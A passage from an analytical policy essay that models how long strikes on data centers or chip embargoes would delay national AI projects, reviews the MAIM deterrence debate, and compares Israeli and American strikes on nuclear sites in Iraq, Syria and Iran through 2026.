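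The weights also survive if anyone, not just the owner, has a copy elsewhere. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If it did, destroying the data center that trained the model wouldn't stop China from using the stolen copy.

### The simplest estimate

Suppose a strike destroys a share f of a country's chips, and its stock of computing power grows by a factor g each year. Just after the strike, the country has 1 − f of its old stock. After t years it has (1 − f) × gᵗ. It is back where it started when this equals 1, which gives the delay in years:

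t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025, and this calculation assumes the same rate. More chips and better chips each contributed a factor of about 1.6 a year. Since ln(2.5) is about 0.916, losing half the chips causes a delay of 0.693/0.916, or 0.76 years, and losing 90% causes a delay of 2.303/0.916, or 2.5 years.

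The growth figure is for individual machines that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up, so it may not apply to a country's whole stock. Pilz and colleagues also estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown at the same rate, about 2.5 times a year, since 2024. Epoch estimates that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023.

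At this rate, 60% of a country's computing power is less than a year old, so destroying that share would undo one year of growth. A single data center is a much smaller share of the world's total. xAI's first Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. By early 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Destroying Colossus would have removed about 1.3% of that, or five days of growth.

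The loss would be far larger for the owner. A small country with one data center might lose all its chips, and the formula would then have no finite answer because there would be no remaining stock to grow. The country's recovery would depend entirely on getting new chips.

### If new chips keep arriving

The formula assumes that deliveries shrink along with the stock, so a country that loses 90% of its chips also receives 90% fewer new ones. That might be right if the strike also hit the chip factories, or if the country bought new chips with revenue from the old ones. Otherwise, deliveries could continue as planned.

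Suppose a country has 100 units of AI chips before a strike. Without the strike, it would have 250 a year later, after deliveries of 150. A strike that destroys 90% of the stock removes 90 units but doesn't affect deliveries, so after t years the country has 100 × 2.5ᵗ − 90 units. The stock returns to 100 when 2.5ᵗ equals 1.9, which takes ln(1.9)/ln(2.5) = 0.642/0.916, or about 0.7 years.

The country is still 90 units behind where it would have been, but those units are a shrinking share of the total. The lag in the last column is how much earlier the country would have reached the same stock without a strike.

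| Years after the strike | Stock without a strike | Stock after a 90% loss | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 190 | 100 | 8 months |
| 1 | 250 | 160 | 6 months |
| 2 | 625 | 535 | 2 months |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,473 | Under 1 month |

Saved weights shorten the delay further. Suppose a training run needs six months on the full stock of chips, and the strike comes after four. If all surviving and new chips go to the run, an owner with a saved copy of the weights finishes just under six months after the strike, compared with about ten months for an owner who has to start again.

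Recovery would be slower in practice because chips need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI cautions that operators may need more time to install chips after delivery, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main limit on growth by 2030. If the country needed a year to rebuild its halls and substations, it would have 10 units running during that year. It could then switch on the 150 units delivered in the meantime and would be about six months behind, as in the table. It would lose most of a year's work, but the delay would have little effect on its computing power afterwards.

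Chip production is already large compared with the number of chips at a single target. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. That many H100s would fill almost 30 data centers of 100 megawatts each. A country with money and willing suppliers could replace the chips in one such data center fairly easily, although it would have to compete with other customers for them.

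### A state that cannot buy replacements

The result changes completely for a country with few suppliers. The simple formula shows how sensitive the delay is to the growth rate.

| Growth in computing power | Delay after losing 50% | Delay after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 0.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 0.76 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
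| 1.2 times a year | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |
| None | No recovery | No recovery |

The top row is close to what Epoch AI expects for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Russia is nearer the bottom because sanctions keep Yandex from buying Nvidia's chips openly. The same strike could therefore delay an American company by a year or two and a sanctioned one by more than a decade.

Controlling chip sales may therefore matter more than the strike itself. According to Epoch, the largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. All are American except Huawei, which is Chinese. A coalition led by the United States and China could cut off the supply of chips to almost any other country. If the two were enemies, the United States could limit China's supply but not end it.

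Even a complete embargo would not hold a country back forever, because its researchers could still find better algorithms. At the rate Scher and colleagues use, each chip could do the work of three of today's chips after one year and nine after two. A country left with 10% of its chips would regain its old effective computing power in about 2.1 years (ln(10)/ln(3)). It would probably take longer, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

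*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that big data centers will eventually become unnecessary for advancing beyond today's models. If so, strikes on them will work for only a limited time, however effective the bombing and embargo are.

### A model of strikes on the United States and China

These estimates treat hardware and research separately, although each affects the other. A researcher has published a more detailed model that links them and estimates how far strikes on computing power would set back American or Chinese work on superintelligence.

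The model's target is the effective compute needed to train either an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips, so a method that halves the computing an AI needs doubles effective compute. The model takes the growth in the world's chips from Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of very fast AI progress. China's share of the chips starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, assuming the United States restricts imports, smuggling and remote access. The starting share is close to Pilz and colleagues' figure of 15% for China, compared with 75% for the United States.

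Another part of the model estimates how much having fewer chips slows improvements in algorithms. The researcher then removed chips from the model, reran the timeline and measured how much later the country reached the target.

| Attack | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|
| One strike on 50 to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long if early, much less if late |
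| Existing computing power and chip factories together | A similar peak, but less decline if late |
| The same, with the destruction of 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

A single strike on data centers has a small effect, which fits the table of deliveries above, where a country that loses even 90% of its chips is only two months behind after two years. Attacking the factories has a larger effect while a country is still adding chips, because most of the chips it will use do not exist yet. Once it has installed most of the chips it needs, cutting off later ones has little effect. An attacker would therefore do best to strike early, but at that point there would be little evidence that the project was dangerous. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same problem in attacks on nuclear programs.

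The researcher concludes that even extensive attacks on compute alone would delay AI by roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence gained at most three years. These delays would also require strikes on several dozen sites, compared with one building each at Osirak and Al Kibar.

The target country could shorten the delay by moving its surviving chips to its leading AI developer. Leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and they use much of that to serve customers. In the model, the government gives the leading company 90% of the surviving chips, and the company uses them all for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories.

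A strike could even leave a company with more computing power than it had before. Suppose the company has 15% of its country's computing power, and a strike destroys 80% of the country's total. If the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 20%, it has 18% of the original total. Other businesses would lose most of their computing power, which a government might accept if it believed it was at war.

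### How far to trust the model

In the model, the target country keeps to its building plans after the attack. But investors and insurers might refuse to back data centers that are likely to be bombed, which would lengthen the delay. The researcher concedes this but thinks a government might fund the construction itself. Construction in the Gulf has continued despite much higher insurance costs, which gives that view some support.

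The target might also stop because its leaders decided to negotiate. The model leaves this possibility out because it tests whether an attacker could stop a country determined to continue. Its results are therefore better evidence about physical recovery than about how governments would behave.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that AI will soon speed up AI research, so that algorithms improve very fast near the end. This assumption is the main reason late strikes gain so little time. If progress in algorithms is slower, or needs more computing power, than in the model, destroying chips would delay a country longer. The estimate of one to five years is best treated as rough.

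The model also applies to two superpowers with many data centers. A country with one large site, no chip industry and no friendly supplier could lose much more time from a single strike. Yudkowsky's rogue data center could be in a country like that, but the model covers the states most able to build superintelligence.

### What the time is worth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare for it and to solve the problems it raises. He and his colleagues want to spread its development over many years, perhaps a decade, through agreed policy.

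No single strike could delay a country with normal access to chips by the 30 years or more that Yudkowsky thought safety research might need. By the simple formula, a delay of ten years would require destroying all but about one chip in 9,500. Even if a strike left only one H100 out of the world's 15 million, the delay would be 18 years. A delay of two or three years could still be valuable if governments were close to an agreement, or if researchers were close to a method for controlling advanced AI.

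The time gained also depends on who else is working on AI. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company was perhaps six months behind American developers. If that is right and China continued, a strike that set American developers back by two and a half years would delay the first superintelligence by only about six months. A strike on the country in second place would not delay it at all if the leader continued.

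An attacker has to weigh these gains against what it would lose. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites, and the owner of a bombed data center could do the same. The world would then have more time but know less about how much was left. Safety researchers could also lose access to the models they wanted to study if the owner moved the project to secret military sites.

A strike can also make a government more determined, as seems to have happened in Iraq. Suppose a country loses half its chips but responds by multiplying its stock by 3.5 each year instead of 2.5. It would return to its original path in a little over two years and then move ahead of it. Few countries could speed up that much when chips are scarce. But if most of a country's computing power was serving ordinary customers, its government could achieve something similar by reassigning chips.

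Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes a plan from Kokotajlo's group under which the United States and China would agree to pause work on AI software while building up huge amounts of computing power. If the deal collapsed, that computing power would make progress dramatically faster. A strike avoids this danger because it destroys chips. But research could continue in the meantime, and the owner could apply its results as soon as new chips arrived.

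### One strike or a campaign

To keep the lag from shrinking, an attacker would have to keep destroying chips. Suppose it destroys 90% of the existing stock and then 90% of every later delivery. The country would always have a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, so it would stay two and a half years behind. But its computing power would still grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and after two and a half years of constant attack it would have as much as before the first strike. To stop the growth, the attacker would have to destroy every new delivery.

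Each further strike would also need new intelligence, because the owner would have good reason to put new chips in smaller sites and to move old ones, as Yandex says it did within weeks. An attacker can present one strike as a limited act and offer talks the next day, but that offer would be much harder to believe after a year of monthly strikes.

In this calculation, blocking 90% of a country's new chips has the same effect as letting them all arrive and bombing 90% of them. Smuggling would weaken an embargo, and an embargo wouldn't remove chips already installed. But a coalition that controlled the supply could get much of the delay of a long bombing campaign from an embargo and a single strike, or perhaps from the embargo alone.

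## Whether the threat of strikes could deter AI projects

If the owner of a forbidden data center believes a threat to bomb it, the strike may be unnecessary. Past strikes on nuclear sites are a biased sample for judging how often such threats work, because they leave out countries that gave in and were not bombed. The debate about AI, which began in March 2025 with the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore draws mostly on theories of deterrence.

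### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence means making the consequences of an action look so bad that someone decides against it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for it, most of which concern what the target believes. The target has to know which action would bring an attack, and believe the other side would notice it. It also has to believe that the other side is able and willing to attack, and that the target would lose more from the attack than it would gain from the project.

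For a threat to work, the target must also believe it will be safe if it complies. Abecassis does not list this condition, though he suggests studying assurances alongside threats. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stop. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

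Threats can deter by denial or by punishment. In deterrence by denial, the target believes its project would fail, for example because bombs would destroy the data center. In deterrence by punishment, the target believes it would suffer elsewhere even if the project succeeded, for example through attacks on its ports. Strategists often consider denial more stable because the attacker threatens only the thing it objects to.

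### The case for MAIM

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate all others, and might even disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would want to stop the project in either case, and they could, because the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centers and on companies with poor security. The paper concludes that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and that a state that expects sabotage will not make such a bid.

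Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, which damages nothing, then moves up to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. An attacker that starts low gives its rival a chance to back down and shows that it is prepared to go further.

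They also propose measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and let rivals verify where their chips are and inspect their data centers. They would build them away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. For the same reasons, remote sites would make the threat more believable, but they could also make a strike more tempting.

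Each country would in effect leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defenses against each other's missiles. But a missile defense is a separate system that a government can decline to build, whereas a data center used for AI may also serve hospitals and banks. Yandex, for example, uses the same servers for training and for other services, so it would have to buy more machines to move its training to the countryside and leave the rest in town.

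### Whether rivals could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would focus too much on chips and data centers, which are fairly easy to count, although better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had needed much less computing power than they expected. A government counting chips could miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence.

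More spying would not fully solve this. A spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress could also steal its methods, so the rival could not tell whether the spying was for safety monitoring or theft. Arnold expects both countries to respond with secrecy and disinformation.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. This is a fair defense of inspections, but Abecassis points out that a state would have to threaten an attack to obtain the transparency it needs to know when to carry out the threat. The only way around this is to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets outside AI, and he knows of no precedent for that.

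Fast AI progress is harder to observe. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this takes months or years. Climbing the ladder would take much of that time. If an attacker spent a month on each of the five steps, acting and then waiting for a response, it would reach missile strikes in the fourth month. If superintelligence took three months, the attacker would have to skip steps, and the rival would lose the early warnings that are supposed to make the ladder safe.

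### Where the line would be

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design their successors without human researchers. The concern is reasonable, but companies are likely to approach this point gradually. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of such a cycle are arguably visible. If AI's share of the work rises by a few percentage points at a time, a pattern strategists call salami slicing, no single increase looks like a reason for war.

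Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model built to write ordinary software may also prove good at AI research. A foreign government would have to make the same predictions from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. A state could also use an early, minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

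Ambiguity about what would trigger retaliation deters attacks on the power grid partly because a rival loses little by staying well below the threshold. An AI developer would have a strong incentive to test the threshold, because the permitted work closest to recursive self-improvement is also the most profitable.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. His colleagues later did this in the MIRI draft agreement, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s. An early line is easier to state and check, and it leaves more time to respond. But it forbids much harmless work, and a government may doubt that anyone would go to war over chips that have not yet trained anything.

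### Whether losing the project is enough of a threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a state little reason to give up its project.

Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 20 times what the project costs. If it would lose only the project to sabotage, racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%, so the attacker would have to convince it that sabotage would work more than 95% of the time. If the government also expected punishment that did nine times the project's cost in damage, whether or not the project succeeded, racing would be worthwhile only when the chance of success was above 50%. That would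 make the threat much stronger, but mainly because the attacker would be threatening a far wider conflict.

This leaves out two opposing factors. Leaders often dislike gambling with huge sums, so a threat might deter them even at better odds than these. But if they expect a rival to build superintelligence first, staying out also looks dangerous, and they may accept worse odds.

Sabotage is unlikely to achieve a 95% success rate. Strikes on computing power alone would probably delay a superpower by a few years at most. Abecassis notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going, but more slowly. The games are a small sample and depend on their designers' assumptions, but they show how players reason when sabotage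 delays their project rather than ending it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some rivals might continue despite the threat. They say MAIM would still be useful if it slowed such a rival, made it spend money on protection and steered it away from the riskiest methods. They hope to prevent a destabilizing project for some years, until states can agree on something better. This aim is reasonable but more modest than stopping any bid for dominance.

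### Whether anyone would carry it out

RAND's critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit fewer targets, since most of the leading work happens at a limited number of sites. But even several dozen missile strikes on a nuclear power would be hard to present as a limited operation.

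The target can also make threats. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States adopt a public policy for deterring attacks on its AI infrastructure, backed by a more detailed classified one. Its suggested responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

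The escalation ladder is the best answer to these doubts, because China could begin with covert action instead of threatening missiles. Cyberattacks between the two countries are already routine. However, a government would readily carry out only the least damaging attacks, and would be most afraid to use those that could destroy a data center. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this problem could get worse, because developers might learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, leaving only the threat of missiles.

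Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability based on his own judgment. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25%. The second estimate assumes actual attacks, so threats alone would presumably be less likely to work.

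### Reasons to hurry and to hide

A country that fears sabotage can try to finish its AI project before it is sabotaged. Mazarr argues that the first country to reach superintelligence could block any attack on it, which would reward the fastest developer. Arnold describes how fear could then escalate, with each side suspecting that the other will attack if its rival seems close to success. This gives each side a reason to attack first, and knowing that the other has the same reason makes both more afraid.

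A state threatened with strikes can also hide its AI project, as Iraq did with its nuclear program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its data centers and deliberately make its AI progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without clear red lines.

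Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money, which would slow the project, and that a country that hardened its sites and refused all talks would reveal its intentions. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM adds that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data center while it was being built.

That reply was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Since the drone strikes of 2026, the UAE, Ukraine and Russia have all considered protecting or burying data centers for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Concrete and interceptors are now ordinary precautions, so they are much weaker evidence of what an owner intends.

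Some RAND researchers would encourage such protection. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both make their AI systems and societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict through resilience without holding back American progress. These measures might well make war less likely, but they would do nothing to stop a dangerous project, and they would make a ban harder to enforce because the same defenses would protect a rogue data center.

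### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what made MAD work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is usually clear, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to retaliate. An advance in AI has no clear starting point, and sabotage may fail.

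Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first, whereas MAD kept the peace because striking first was useless.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics take the comparison too literally. They write that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state would disrupt a threatening project before it could do harm. They consider American action against Iran's nuclear program a closer parallel. This answers several objections, including the difficulty of identifying an attacker, since even anonymous sabotage can make a project look hopeless. But it also means that the evidence for MAIM comes from Iran rather than from the long nuclear peace.

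### Backing a treaty or backing one country's lead

The threat of strikes can be used to enforce a ban that applies to everyone or to protect one country's lead in AI. The difference matters most to a target deciding whether it will be safe if it complies.

| What the target must believe | Threat that backs a treaty | Threat that backs one country's lead |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the line | A published limit on chips or training | The leader's view of what is too close |
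| Others will see a violation | Inspections, where the target allows them | Mainly espionage |
| The attacker will act | Plausible against a weak state, doubtful against a nuclear power | The same, probably with fewer allies |
| Compliance brings safety | The same limits on the attacker | The leader's promise of restraint |

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal has elements of both. It would hold back every country's bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja say its more stable forms would include verification and enforcement. But the strategy also calls for the United States to stay competitive, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and Schmidt, describes MAIM as partly a way to "maintain strategic advantage". A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that this means American advantage.

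A promise of restraint from the country leading in AI would be hard to believe. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, because a superintelligence would free it from the pressures that normally make governments keep their promises. He suggests building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but expects the United States to be reluctant to do so. Under a treaty, China would not need to trust such a promise as long as inspectors could confirm that the United States was not building a superintelligence either.

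### Iran under threat

American presidents of both parties said for years that they might use force to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and Israel threatened to attack on its own. Iran continued to enrich uranium. These threats were more believable than a threat against China would be, because Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation and the United States and Israel both had far stronger air forces.

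Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set the clearest red line at the United Nations in September 2012, when he said Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20% for one bomb, roughly 240 kilograms. IAEA inspectors measured the stock regularly, so everyone could see how close Iran was to the limit. Iran stayed below it by converting some of the material into another form, but it also installed more centrifuges. The threat affected Iran's behavior without preventing it from getting closer to a bomb.

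The 2015 nuclear deal, which gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits and inspections, achieved more. According to the IAEA, Iran was keeping to the limits when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In April 2021, an explosion cut power to the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60%. The sabotage was supposed to show resolve, but Iran's program became more dangerous afterward, although Iran may also have wanted leverage in talks then under way.

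Israel's threats protected its position as the only nuclear power in the region, so they resemble a threat meant to protect one country's lead in AI. The 2015 nuclear deal was closer to a treaty, though it did not restrict Israel and relied more on economic rewards than on the threat of bombing. Iran's program was smallest under the deal, when Iran gained something by complying, but that lasted only until the United States left in 2018. In June 2025 Israel attacked two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet again, which gave Iran little reason to think talking would protect it.

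The threats may still have kept Iran from building a bomb and, since 2025, from repairing its enrichment plants. A similar result would give less protection with AI. Iran could stop at enriching uranium to 60% and still be several steps from a weapon, which left others some time to respond. An AI developer that stopped just short of a forbidden model might need only a few more weeks on the same chips to finish training it.

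## When strikes have led to wider war

If a threat fails, the attacker has to back down or carry it out, and carrying it out may start a war. Israel's raids on single reactors in Iraq and Syria did not start wars. The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was part of a war that ended after twelve days, but the war that began on 28 February 2026 was still unresolved in early December.

### Why Iraq and Syria did not strike back

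When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq was nine months into its war with Iran and was in a poor position to fight a second enemy. It also had no border with Israel, and its missiles could not reach that far. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Libya hoped to attack Israel's Dimona reactor in retaliation and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help, but neither showed much interest.

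During the 1991 Gulf War, ten years after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site and missed. The missiles had a longer range than those Iraq had in 1981. Iraq mainly wanted to draw Israel into the war and split the coalition it was fighting, so retaliation for Osirak was at most a secondary motive. Still, a country that cannot strike back at the time of a raid may be able to do so later.

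Syria was in a better position to retaliate in 2007 than Iraq had been in 1981. It bordered Israel, was not fighting anyone else, and had missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Israel therefore said nothing publicly about its raid on the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoir that Olmert had asked for total secrecy to avoid backing Syria into a corner.

Israel's silence made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, because a leader who does nothing after a public attack looks weak to his own people and may invite another. Since Israel had not claimed the strike, Assad could give his own account of it. He said that Israel had hit an unused military building, which left Syria with little to avenge. He also had his own reason to play down the strike, since admitting the truth would have exposed Syria's breach of its safeguards obligations.

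Few leaders condemned Israel's raid on the Syrian reactor, according to Fuhrmann, and American officials waited seven months before describing the reactor in public. They said then that earlier publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018.

A coalition enforcing an AI agreement would find this silence hard to copy. Customers of a commercial data center would notice its loss within minutes. A government that had built a secret cluster might well prefer to deny it, as Syria did, but the MIRI draft would require the attacker to name its target publicly. Silence would also give other countries no warning, so the coalition would have to choose between sparing the target humiliation and deterring others.

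### Twelve days in June 2025

Iran was able to strike back and under heavy pressure to do so. Israel had bombed air defenses, missile sites and nuclear facilities, and killed several of Iran's top commanders. It had also killed nuclear scientists and immediately claimed responsibility, which it had not done in its earlier covert operations, according to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. Israel's attacks killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by Iran's official count.

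Iran was much more careful with the United States. On 23 June, the day after the United States dropped 14 of its heaviest bombs on Iran, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that hosts American troops. Iran had warned of the attack, air defenses stopped nearly all the missiles, and nobody died. Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours.

Iran's reply let its leaders tell their public they had answered in kind, and it left the United States with no deaths to avenge. The United States had made it easier to stop by hitting only three nuclear sites, in one night, and not targeting Iran's leaders. Trump could also say he had achieved his aim.

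### The war that began with Khamenei's death

The second war began differently, with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader for more than three decades, and other senior officials. Iran fired at Israel and at American bases the same day. Within 48 hours it had hit targets in Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the UAE, including Amazon data centers. A drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes, Iran hasn't lost*.

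Iran's allies soon joined in. Hezbollah fired its first rockets from Lebanon on 2 March, and Yemen's Houthis fired their first missiles on 28 March, according to *Timeline* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Iran's government survived the killing of its supreme leader. Within nine days a clerical assembly had replaced him with his son Mojtaba, whom observers consider even more hostile to the United States, according to AP's *Here’s where things stand after a tentative, 2-week Iran ceasefire took effect* (2026). By early April Iran had launched more than 5,000 drones and 2,100 ballistic missiles, by the count of an American institute with close ties to the Israeli military.

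The American military said it had destroyed over 150 Iranian ships, effectively eliminating the navy. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil normally passes, to most shipping. The price of Brent crude rose from about $66 a barrel before the war to more than $110 in March, so countries that had taken no part in the decision to attack Iran also paid more for oil.

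### Truce, memorandum and blockade

The heaviest fighting ended in April, but attempts to settle the war failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 April | Two-week ceasefire, later extended by Trump without a time limit |
| 11 April | Talks in Islamabad, with no agreement |
| 13 April | Start of the American blockade of Iranian ports |
| 17–18 June | Memorandum allowing 60 days to reach a final deal; suspension of the blockade |
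| 25–28 June | Attack on a ship, American strikes, Iranian missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain, then a stand-down |
| 7–8 July | Return of American oil sanctions; strikes by both sides |
| 12–13 July | More American strikes; return of the blockade |
| 18 July | Iran's announcement that it had stopped carrying out the memorandum |
| 17 August | End of the 60 days, with no successor agreement |

The sources disagree slightly on some dates. The Jerusalem Post dates the ceasefire to 7 April and Xinhua to the 8th, probably because of the time difference between Washington and the Middle East. Xinhua reports that the two sides signed the memorandum on 18 June, while The Indian Express' *US and Iran ‘stand down’ on strikes* (2026) gives the 17th. Both dates are consistent with Del Valle and Dymova's report in *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions* that the memorandum took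 effect on the 18th. The dates of the blockade come from the Russian magazine Expert.

The end of the memorandum is harder to date. Trump called it "over" on 8 July, but Del Valle and Dymova reported that week that neither side had formally scrapped it and that some of its terms still held. Raufoglu reports in *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz* that the United States began a new wave of strikes on 12 July, after Iran had declared the strait closed and hit a commercial ship. So the agreement had broken down in practice by mid-July, five weeks before it expired.

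The fighting in the autumn was partly hidden. As of early November, the last attack on Iran that American officials had acknowledged was in September, according to The Korea Times' *US conducted defensive strikes on Iranian targets in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that officials later told NBC News that the two countries had been trading attacks almost daily and that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its own. One official said Washington had kept quiet to avoid suggesting that it was preparing another large campaign, according to Israel National News' *US hit Iran's Qeshm Island as part of secret strikes campaign*.

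Silence seems to have limited the fighting in the Gulf but could not end it. Iran was still attacking ships and the United States was still blockading Iran's ports, so each side had a reason to fire again. At Al Kibar, by contrast, one raid had destroyed the reactor in dispute.

In November, Qatar proposed an interim deal under which the United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen funds, and Iran would reopen the strait and admit nuclear inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. carries out targeted strikes on Iran* (2026). Iran wanted more concessions before it would discuss its nuclear program. On 1 December, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade for as long as necessary. Iranian officials said they had plans to break it, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

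A third round of heavy fighting may have been close. Officials from two Middle Eastern countries said at the end of November that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking Iran again and that the Trump administration had discouraged it. Netanyahu's office denied this, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected*. One of the officials said Netanyahu was willing to attack alone but wanted American help against Iran's counterattack.

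That help has become scarcer. CSIS analysts estimate that the American stock of Patriot interceptors has fallen by about 65% and will not recover until mid-2029, Hindustan Times reported.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al Kibar, 2007 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
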